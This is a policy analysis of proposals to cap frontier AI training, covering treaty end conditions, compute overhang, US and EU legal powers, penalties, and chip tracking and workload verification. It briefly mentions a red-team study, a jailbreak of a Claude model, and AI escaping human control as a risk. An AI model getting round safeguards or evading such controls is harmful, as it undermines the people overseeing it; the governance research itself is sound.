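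Perplexity depends on the test text and on how the software cuts that text into tokens, so companies would need a common test, and a developer could deliberately make a model do badly on it. Reinforcement learning rewards success at tasks rather than prediction, so it could make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover those gains. MIRI's complaint about scaling laws also applies, because perplexity is another form of the same prediction error and nobody knows which value is dangerous.

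The Institute for Progress (IFP) is more reluctant to slow AI down. It wants the government to identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move its chips and staff into serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Compute would go to much the same uses as under the AI Futures Project's shares, but only after a company had crossed a threshold.

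That condition could make agreement easier, because people who doubt that AI will ever automate its own development would expect the thresholds never to matter. It could also leave the government very little time to respond if progress suddenly accelerated, and the institute itself asks how long policymakers would have. For now, the institute recommends preparation, such as guidelines from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency. It wants the center to have a budget of at least $84 million a year.

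### Deciding when it ends

Most proposals cover starting a cap in much more detail than ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks for precedents in eight sets of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of the treaties defines the success that would make it unnecessary. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied country can leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under its withdrawal clause, and other governments still dispute whether North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid.

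Finke then grades seven possible conditions for loosening a compute limit. The criteria include accuracy (how well the condition reflects the real level of risk), verifiability (whether everyone can tell when someone has met it) and sovereignty (how much freedom governments keep).

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
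| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Terms to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Progress in safety is the only condition he rates as highly accurate, but it is hard to test well. He describes a study in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded, but no single tester did so in all ten test cases. When the system was opened to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its limit because of a safeguard that failed in less than a week.

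The decision to end a cap could depend on how many AI incidents occur. Incidents are relatively easy to count, and one database recorded 370 in 2025. But someone who wanted the cap to continue could cause incidents on purpose, and several years with few incidents from restricted models would be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe. Ending the cap on a fixed date would be simpler, but developers would spend the last months before it preparing to resume the restricted training.

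Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any country could withdraw after an extraordinary event with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. This short notice period would let member countries keep up if an outsider suddenly started to build.

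This seems more realistic than trying to define safe AI before signing, but five years is a long time to keep a cap fixed. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would by then allow what takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. Finke accepts that a compute limit alone won't stop AI from improving, and his plan would need one of the remedies above for the organisation to finish its work before the cap loses most of its effect.

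The deadline also favours governments that want to resume. They could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to end. MIRI's draft favours governments that don't want to resume, since it stays in force until the danger has passed. Its suggested conditions include years of proven success in making AI follow human intentions and a consensus that the methods work. Scher and colleagues think meeting them could take decades. The deadline in Finke's version might make it easier for governments to sign, but would also make it easier to abandon.

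### The overhang

Critics of pauses often argue that they store up a larger leap for later. The argument makes four claims:

1. Chips accumulate while training is restricted.
2. Better methods accumulate too, and developers can't fully use them.
3. When the restriction ends, developers can apply both at once.
4. The resulting leap is more dangerous than the progress that the restriction prevented.

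For a short pause, the first three claims show only that it gains less time than it lasts. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and chips keep arriving during a one-year pause, the first run afterwards can be 4.5 times as large as the last one before it. That returns the frontier to its old trend but not above it, and safety researchers have still had the extra year.

Forethought, a research group, makes a stronger case against Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China. Plan A would hold back software from around 2030, just before AI could take over AI research, but let the stock of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase in chips makes self-accelerating progress five times faster, a burst of progress that would have taken a year without the extra chips would take two weeks if the deal broke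 down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

Governments could also limit chip production to prevent a build-up. Forethought leans towards doing this first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. It sees two drawbacks: software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and large models that reason in readable text may be safer than small ones whose reasoning people can't follow. But governments would find it easier to add chips later than to give them up.

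Unused methods are harder to deal with. Under Plan A, companies would publish their research and an international consortium would forbid the methods it judged too dangerous, so a country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. MIRI's research ban would leave fewer methods to adopt. Methods untried in a large run might fail at first, although a cheater with a hundred times as many chips could soon test them.

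A planned ending can be gradual, and Finke assumes that governments would raise the limit in small steps. The size of each step would have to account for improvements in training methods. If those methods became three times as efficient each year, raising the cap tenfold after three years would permit runs equivalent to 270 times the original limit with the original methods. Gradual increases would not help if the agreement collapsed.

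How dangerous a leap would be depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought says that if uncontrolled AI progress were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it faster could hardly increase the risk. But if the risk were 10%, and a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented a runaway acceleration, a large stock of chips could increase the risk dramatically. The evidence doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth. AI that does its own research accelerates only if extra research effort brings a large enough return, and according to Epoch AI, published estimates of that return fall on both sides of the threshold.

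Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction to protect against a collapse. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If one country cheated, the other could cut off the messages and destroy the sites. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the threat covers computing power built after the deal, and each country would keep its older chips in storage.

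Forethought doubts that the other side could detect cheating and strike fast enough. Once a burst of progress takes only days, a cheater might finish before the other side noticed, or copy its model elsewhere before the strike. A third power would make enforcement harder. If Europe split its data centres between sites near the United States and sites near China, neither country could stop Europe alone, and Europe and China could cheat together.

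The victim might also decide not to strike. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody fires, but here at least one government has to be willing to strike and to lose its own data centres in retaliation. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. By 2040 that could mean destroying most of the physical economy in both countries.

China would have a particular reason to hesitate before punishing American cheating. In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35%. After mutual destruction only the stored chips would remain, of which China has 8% and the United States 80%. China's computing power would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth, so the threat would restrain China more than the United States.

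Forethought suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems decide whether to bomb the data centres, without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could ruin both economies before anyone had checked it. The AI Futures Project considers the mechanism less important for a cap in one country, because such a cap would probably end before so much unused computing power had built up.

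## Legal powers and penalties

A government could enforce a cap on training inside its own borders with courts, fines and prison sentences rather than threats of military strikes on data centres, but it would first need the legal power to impose the cap. No American statute clearly gives the president that power, and the European Commission's new powers over AI models mostly concern their sale. A direct power to stop a training run exists only in proposals.

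### Emergency powers in the United States

The AI Futures Project thinks that, with very little preparation, the US government "could already require" companies to slow frontier AI. Readers of its blog disputed this, and one narrowed the question to two statutes, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 and the Defense Production Act of 1950. Neither mentions training runs, and no president has used either to slow a technology.

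The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad block or prohibit dealings in property. A foreign country or citizen must have an interest in the property. Presidents mostly use the act for sanctions, and an order that stopped a Chinese company from renting American chips would fit that pattern well. The act would be much harder to apply to an American company that trains its own model in Texas on chips it owns, although government lawyers might point to foreign shareholders or customers as the foreign interest.

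The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA on 20 February 2026, ruling six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a president can't use it to impose tariffs. The government had relied on the act's power to "regulate" imports, but the majority held that a power to regulate doesn't include a power to tax. Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before they accept a claim to vast economic or political power. The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough.

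The reader on the AI Futures Project's blog took the ruling as strong evidence against a cap, partly because the opinion counted the lack of any earlier use against the president. That goes a little too far, because only three justices supported the point about earlier use, and IEEPA expressly allows a president to "prevent or prohibit" transactions, so a ban is closer to its wording than a tax was. The requirement of a foreign interest seems a bigger obstacle to a cap on American companies.

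The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of others and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Presidents have used it to speed up production, as with ventilators in 2020, whereas a cap on training would reduce what data centres do. A president could perhaps still use the allocation power to impose a cap, by assigning so many chips to defence work that no company had enough left for a large training run. But a court would probably ask whether the government needed the chips or only wanted to keep companies from training models on them.

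The Defense Production Act is more useful for finding out about training than for limiting it. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A president could also order limits on training without a statute. Truman acted without one in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

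Companies sometimes obey demands that a court might reject. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable model was offline for at least a week, and the Trump administration said it could return once Anthropic had fixed a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's restrictions. The newsletter *AI #173* argued that Anthropic couldn't fix it, since a model that is good at writing secure code can also attack code. The dispute was about the use of a finished model, but a company that needs the government's goodwill would find it almost as hard to refuse a request to stop training.

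### Amodei's five principles

Congress could settle the question of authority with a new law. Amodei's outline of 30 November has five parts, and the waiting period is the fourth. The first would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed private testers would then examine the most advanced models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as its employees.

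The fifth part comes closest to a cap. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the government could stop a company from training or using a model if its capabilities had passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not improved to match. A company could therefore train ever larger models as long as its safeguards improved enough. Regulators would have to judge whether they had during training, or from a forecast, because after the run they could only block the finished model's use.

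Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. He opposes broad preemption, in which federal rules override state rules, Zvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. InfoCom reports that obeying the new rules wouldn't shield a company from lawsuits, so a developer that passed every test could still have to compensate people its model harmed.

Anthropic's lobbyists had recently supported something weaker. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told readers to judge the company by its actions. According to Common Dreams, the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was an industry draft from October that would override some state laws. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes what appears to be the same draft, under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than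 $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A regulator could hardly apply that test to a planned training run, because nobody can estimate the casualties from a model that doesn't exist yet.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act initially leaves much less to a regulator's judgement. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

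The House bill counts both integer and floating-point operations toward its threshold of 10^25. Some chips can also do AI arithmetic with whole numbers, so a developer could otherwise switch formats to stay under the limit. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

Until that department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that hadn't yet been released. Unless the bill makes an exception for repairs, a company that found a dangerous flaw in a model already on sale couldn't retrain the model to remove it. The condition for ending the pause is also odd, because a president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty, and would have to build the regulator before training could resume.

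After the pause, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute the most advanced models. The department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, changed or disabled, according to Tom's Guide.

The scope of the permanent ban depends on how the law defines superintelligence, and the sponsors have changed their wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor might have argued that existing models already did so. The Standard describes the House bill as covering systems that surpass people in most fields or are able to destroy or disempower humanity. The second criterion could still apply to a model that is weaker than people at most things but very good at hacking.

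Senator Bernie Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises, including Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause scaling if its safeguards fell behind. Some of the companies' employees support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and said "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

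### The president's veto

The White House prefers voluntary arrangements. The Standard reports that Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before companies release new models. In June he also set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that Republicans in Congress have mostly followed him.

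Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, which would take only four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin doesn't expect a strong bill to get that many votes unless another incident shocks the public.

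He is more hopeful about narrower measures. Members of both parties are concerned that China may be stealing the weights of American models, and Congress could require companies to fix their security before training more powerful models. This would be a conditional pause on training, although few of its supporters would describe it that way. Congress could also attach provisions to spending or defence bills, which presidents find hard to veto. It could also question company staff under oath about the models they are training and how much compute they use.

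New rules may come too late even if a bill passes. The reader who raised *Learning Resources* on the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that the whole process would take four to six years, including 12 to 24 months to write regulations. The reader noted that Congress took eight months to pass the Sarbanes–Oxley accounting law after the energy company Enron collapsed. Another reader replied that Congress passed emergency laws within days of 11 September 2001 and during the Covid pandemic. Regulations can also be quick. The November rule on rented computing power took effect three days after the Commerce Department issued it. But officials wrote that rule under existing export laws, and a new department would have to hire staff first.

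### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and appoint outside experts. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or have the model withdrawn.

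The EU AI Act lets a developer start a training run of any size without permission, and it largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will, so the deadline can begin to run before training starts. The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, so a provider that intends to sell in Europe should be managing risks during training. Officials could ask about those risks during a run and warn that they might later keep the model off the market.

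The Commission probably couldn't order the run to stop. It might argue that a halt is one way to reduce a systemic risk, but the act's explicit restrictions concern a model's availability on the market. A company could also keep its strongest model off the market and use it only in-house to build the next one, which is the use Amodei's waiting period is meant to control.

### An international agency

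MIRI's treaty would create an agency that could halt training. The version published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by two of MIRI's leaders, calls it the ISIA. Before any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a government would have to send the agency all the training code and an estimate of the total compute, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency could refuse permission if that access was inadequate. It would also approve in advance a set of small changes that the developer could make during the run.

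If the agency didn't answer within 30 days, the run could go ahead. But the agency could extend its review as often as it liked, so the deadline offers little protection. A government that objected to the delay could only appeal to the agency's director or its Executive Council. Once training began, staff could ask for copies of the partly trained model. If they saw worrying behaviour, the agency could pause that run or a whole class of runs until it considered them safe. For example, one bad result from a new kind of reinforcement learning could stop every run in the member countries that was using the method under supervision.

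The exemptions for work such as medical technology would need a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, which could also presume approval for certain runs below 10^24 FLOP. Six members of a 15-member council could therefore block an exemption, while a pause would need no vote. This fits MIRI's belief that wrongly permitting work is far worse than wrongly delaying it, but it would also give the agency's staff a great deal of power over researchers whose work is harmless.

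The agency would depend on governments to carry out its orders. Each member would promise not to permit banned training runs in its jurisdiction, and would need national laws to punish companies that conducted them. A government that discovered such a run would have to report and halt it. If a government refused to comply, the others could take what MIRI's draft calls "protective actions", which range from trade restrictions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on the hardware.

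### What a violation would cost

| Legal basis | Status | What a developer would risk |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Law, never used to limit training | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for a wilful violation |
| Defense Production Act | Law, never used to limit training | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison |
| EU AI Act | Law, without a power to license training | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and loss of the European market |
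| Sanders–Casar bill | In committee | Up to 20 years in prison, a ten-year ban from the industry, forfeiture of assets, dissolution |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Proposal | Penalties under national law |

A European fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion could reach €600 million. A company that expected an illegal model to earn several billion might choose to pay it. Forfeiture is a better deterrent because it removes the reason for cheating. Tom's Guide reports that companies could lose intellectual property connected with a violation under the Sanders–Casar bill. That would presumably include the model's weights, though copies of them could survive.

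The bill's sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The threat may not be very credible against a company whose models run in hospitals and government offices, because dissolving it would disrupt those customers. Imprisoning the people in charge would disrupt them less. The bill reserves prison for those who act recklessly, which should protect an engineer who underestimated a run's compute by a few per cent, but not an executive who ignored repeated warnings that the run was about to cross the limit.

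### Favouritism and political abuse

An official who can stop a training run could use that power to help a favoured company or punish a critic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the regulator is the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Le Pogam argues that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave well but not at all about the officials who would have the power to shut it down. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* raises the same worry about an international committee, predicting that the largest companies would staff it and set standards that only they could meet.

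The official could harm a company through delay alone, without winning a case. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. A few weeks of unexplained review could therefore cost a company more than many fines. Ball was criticising government control over who may use finished models, but a delay to training also delays these earnings, and rivals who face no delay can take the customers.

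Whether a limit favours incumbents depends on its design. Le Pogam thinks that rules designed for companies with large legal teams would keep newcomers out. A high compute threshold avoids part of that problem, because a start-up that never approaches 10^25 FLOP has nothing to report. The company most at risk is a well-funded challenger about to reach the frontier. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, existing firms could apparently keep selling large models they had already released, while the challenger couldn't train its first.

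A uniform compute limit is the best protection against favouritism between companies that are still training. If the limit is 10^25 operations, a run of 1.2 × 10^25 breaks it whoever owns the chips, and a company that suspects unequal treatment can point to a rival's run. Thresholds that depend on safeguards give officials more discretion. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can reliably judge models case by case, and warn that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reports. Even a uniform limit could be abused, because a secretary who adjusted it every year could set it just above a friendly company's next run. A law might therefore delay each change until a year or two after its announcement.

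Independent auditors could make it harder for officials to invent a violation and for companies to hide one. The law has to require companies to give them access. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that companies taking part in a risk review by METR could redact findings or withdraw, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to enter and can arrive unannounced. The law would also need to stop companies from choosing the most lenient auditor and officials from choosing the most hostile one.

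Courts provide the last check, and *Learning Resources*, the tariff case, shows that they will rule against a president. But that decision came about a year after the first tariffs, and most of the largest training runs have taken only two to four months. If a judge suspended a halt order during the case, the developer could finish the run before the court reached a decision, but if the order stayed in force, an innocent company could lose most of a year. A cap would work better if halt orders lapsed after a few weeks unless the government persuaded a court to extend them.

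## Checking when and where chips are used

An order to stop a training run achieves little, even if a judge upholds it, unless officials can tell whether the company obeyed. Self-reporting is no substitute for outside checks, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, so officials need to find out where the chips are and what they are computing at a given time. If they can't, they could require chips that are unable to do the forbidden work.

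*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines simple checks that the United States could introduce in about a year. They would show whether exported chips stay where they should, whether the companies that buy or rent them are legitimate, and whether anyone uses them for prohibited purposes. A treaty on training would need stronger checks, because a government could try to deceive the inspectors.

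### Where is the chip?

A registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and location, and the owner has to report every sale or move. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements by controlling hardware, and most of them include a registry. They think authorities could follow every new chip from the factory to the data centre, because TSMC dominates advanced packaging and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory.

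Chips that companies have already bought are harder to register. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but the large data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the world total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

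Inspectors can test a registry without checking every chip. If a share *f* of the registered chips is missing from a site and inspectors look for *n* of them at random, then:

**chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n***

If the owner of a site with 10,000 registered chips has moved 100 of them elsewhere, inspectors who look for a random sample of 300 have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The owner must not know the inspection date in advance, or they could return the missing chips in time. The test also can't reveal chips that nobody registered.

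Location attestation would let the chips themselves confirm where they are between inspections. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't prepare an answer in advance. No signal travels faster than light, so:

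**maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives one millisecond after the query must be at most 150 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which would reduce the limit to 100 km, but a careful inspector would still use 150 km because the signal might have travelled over a faster radio link.

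This is accurate enough to tell most countries apart. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is about 2,000 km away, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. A response within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, but it can't show whether the chip is in Singapore or just across the border in Malaysia. To confirm that a chip is inside a particular building, the server would have to be on the site and measure time in microseconds, each of which corresponds to 150 metres.

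An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip might be in China or on a congested network in Malaysia. Each millisecond the chip takes to compute its signature also adds 150 km to the possible distance. If an owner managed to copy the secret key out of the chip, a cheap computer near the server could answer while the chip worked somewhere else. Authorities would also have to decide what to do about chips that don't answer, since some will be broken or switched off and others smuggled.

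Investigators now find smuggled chips late and mostly through paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to authorise chips over 5G mobile networks, describes two prosecutions in California. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia from October 2022 to July 2025. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of a server business over shipments worth more than $300 million. Both cases rest on shipping and payment records that investigators pieced together months or years afterwards. If the shipments in the first case began almost three years before the charges, a buyer had time for several large training runs.

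### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a law on chip location since May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). News reports differ on what it requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a press release from the House committee on China, describes location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill doesn't force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown.

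The committee's text supports the Korean report. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a passage that would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism". Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as one, as would timed signals. The Commerce Department would choose between the two and have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

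Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits give owners time to move incriminating equipment off-site. That is a real danger, but the quoted passage would not stop the Commerce Department from auditing without notice.

The industry disputes whether chip tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment, so the claim depends on the word of a cosponsor of the bill.

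In mid-November the act was one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers might add to the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected in December. The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. That bill still needs House approval.

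Neither bill would limit training. The passage Rehman quotes covers only chips that companies export, or transfer within foreign countries, so it wouldn't help anyone check a data centre in Texas. A cap on American developers would need a separate law that applied the same technology to chips in the United States.

### What is the chip doing, and when?

Inspectors need different evidence for different limits. To check a pause, they have to tell training from inference. They have to know how much computing was done to check a rate cap, and when it was done to check an operating window. A waiting period is harder to check because they have to know which model someone is using and for what.

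| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The amount, time and type of work on each chip | Work that the owner leaves out or misdescribes | Ordinary logs are common, but logs that a government can't falsify still need development |
| Re-running samples | False descriptions of declared work | Hidden work fitted into spare time | Researchers have proposed methods but not settled the details |
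| Network taps | Heavy traffic between groups of chips | Training inside one group, and the content of encrypted traffic | Proposed, and it is unclear whether they would cover every case |
| Power measurements | Work whose electrical pattern differs from the permitted kinds | Training disguised to look like permitted work | Laboratory tests |

A useful log would include a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory, which is a short number computed from all the weights that changes if any of them changes. The fingerprint stays the same while the chip serves customers with a finished model, but changes after each update during a training run. The owner could send inspectors a fingerprint of the log every hour so that no one could later rewrite the log undetected.

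But if the owner controls the software that writes the log, the entries can be false from the start. Inspectors therefore need a way to test them.

Inspectors can check what chips were used for by repeating some of the work. The chips' owner hands over the code, the data and the weights saved at the start of a chosen hour, and inspectors run that hour again on hardware they trust. If the result matches the weights saved at the end of the hour, the owner described that hour's work truthfully. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023. If 5% of the logged hours are false, a random sample of 60 hours has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, so inspectors would need to repeat only a tiny part of a long run.

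But a match doesn't prove that the chip did nothing else. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, and tells inspectors that they run at 36% utilisation when they reach 40%. It could finish all its declared work in 90% of the time and use the remaining 10% for something else. The hidden work would average 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Utilisation in large runs ranges from 30% to 50%, so the false figure would look normal. Inspectors would have to measure how fast each job can run on identical hardware, as well as check that its results are correct.

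Re-running has practical problems too. Chips round their results and don't always add numbers in the same order, so a repeat can end with slightly different weights even when the company has told the truth. Inspectors have to allow for these small differences while still catching false claims. Companies also won't want to hand their code and weights to a foreign inspector, so the repeat would have to happen in a secure room that both sides trust.

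Network taps depend on the difference in traffic between training a model and using it to answer customers. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data to correct its weights. Chips that run a model for customers receive questions and send back text, which is very little data. A tap on the cables between groups of chips can measure the volume and timing of the traffic even if the owner has encrypted it.

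Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, much as they would generate answers for customers. But they need new weights every time the model improves, so a server that keeps receiving complete sets of weights is probably being used for training. An owner could send new weights less often to avoid attention, but this would make training less efficient.

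Inspectors can measure a chip's electricity use from outside, without having to trust its software. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed it as an open question whether anyone could reliably sort computing into training, inference and other work. Several groups have since tested whether electricity measurements make this possible. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% accuracy on nine types of GPU, using readings from the chips' own sensors.

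Even 98% accuracy would produce many false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose inspectors examine 10,000 short recordings, of which 100 contain hidden training, and the method misclassifies 2% of the recordings with training and 2% of those without. It would flag 98 recordings correctly and 198 by mistake. Because large training runs last for weeks, inspectors could look for chips that trigger alarms day after day, but they would still need another method to investigate those chips.

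Deliberate disguise is a more serious problem. Inspectors usually train a classifier on labelled examples of permitted and forbidden work, including any tricks they can think of, and a cheater will look for a trick they missed. Researchers have begun to collect examples, and the data set for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) contains 930 genuine recordings and 680 adversarial ones, each five seconds long, from an Nvidia H200 chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes how inspectors could instead record the electrical signature of the declared work and flag anything that departs from it. They wouldn't have to foresee each trick, but an owner who changed the software for innocent reasons would presumably need a new recording.

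None of these measurements can show whether a model is helping with AI research, which a waiting period would forbid. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running a classifier over all of a model's prompts, answers and tool use. That would require scanning the private conversations of millions of customers. Inference also needs few chips, so the method would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored nearly all relevant clusters in the world.

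When inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is being used for, they can have it switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this as the fallback because chips without power can't train anything, and inspectors can easily confirm that the power is off. A total shutdown is therefore much easier to verify than a partial limit. But the owner loses all the income from those chips, so a treaty that often relied on the fallback would probably lose support.

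### Can the limit be built into the chip?

A chip could also enforce a limit itself. It would work only with an expiring licence, a signed message from an authority that lets it run for a certain time or perform a certain number of operations. The chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, checks the signature and counts down. When the licence runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new one. Each licence would name a particular chip, so owners couldn't share them, and a smuggled chip would stop working within weeks.

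Licences would suit a rate cap, because the authority could issue only as many operations per month as the cap allowed. They would work less well for a sudden halt. At 40% utilisation, a chip capable of 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^21 operations in 30 days. A site with 10,000 chips and fresh monthly licences could therefore complete a run of 10^25 FLOP after the authority had decided to stop it. With daily licences it could do only a thirtieth of that, but a fault in the licensing system could then quickly disable all the licensed chips, including those that hospitals and banks relied on. The authority would also need to guard its signing key closely, since anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences.

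The best-known plan that relies on such licences is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues. It proposes a scheme called the Pause Button, which would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the scheme combines expiring licences with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, slower links between chips, identity checks on cloud customers and caps on chip production. Their comparison lists no measures in the plan for finding hidden sites, so the scheme would work only on chips that the authorities already knew about.

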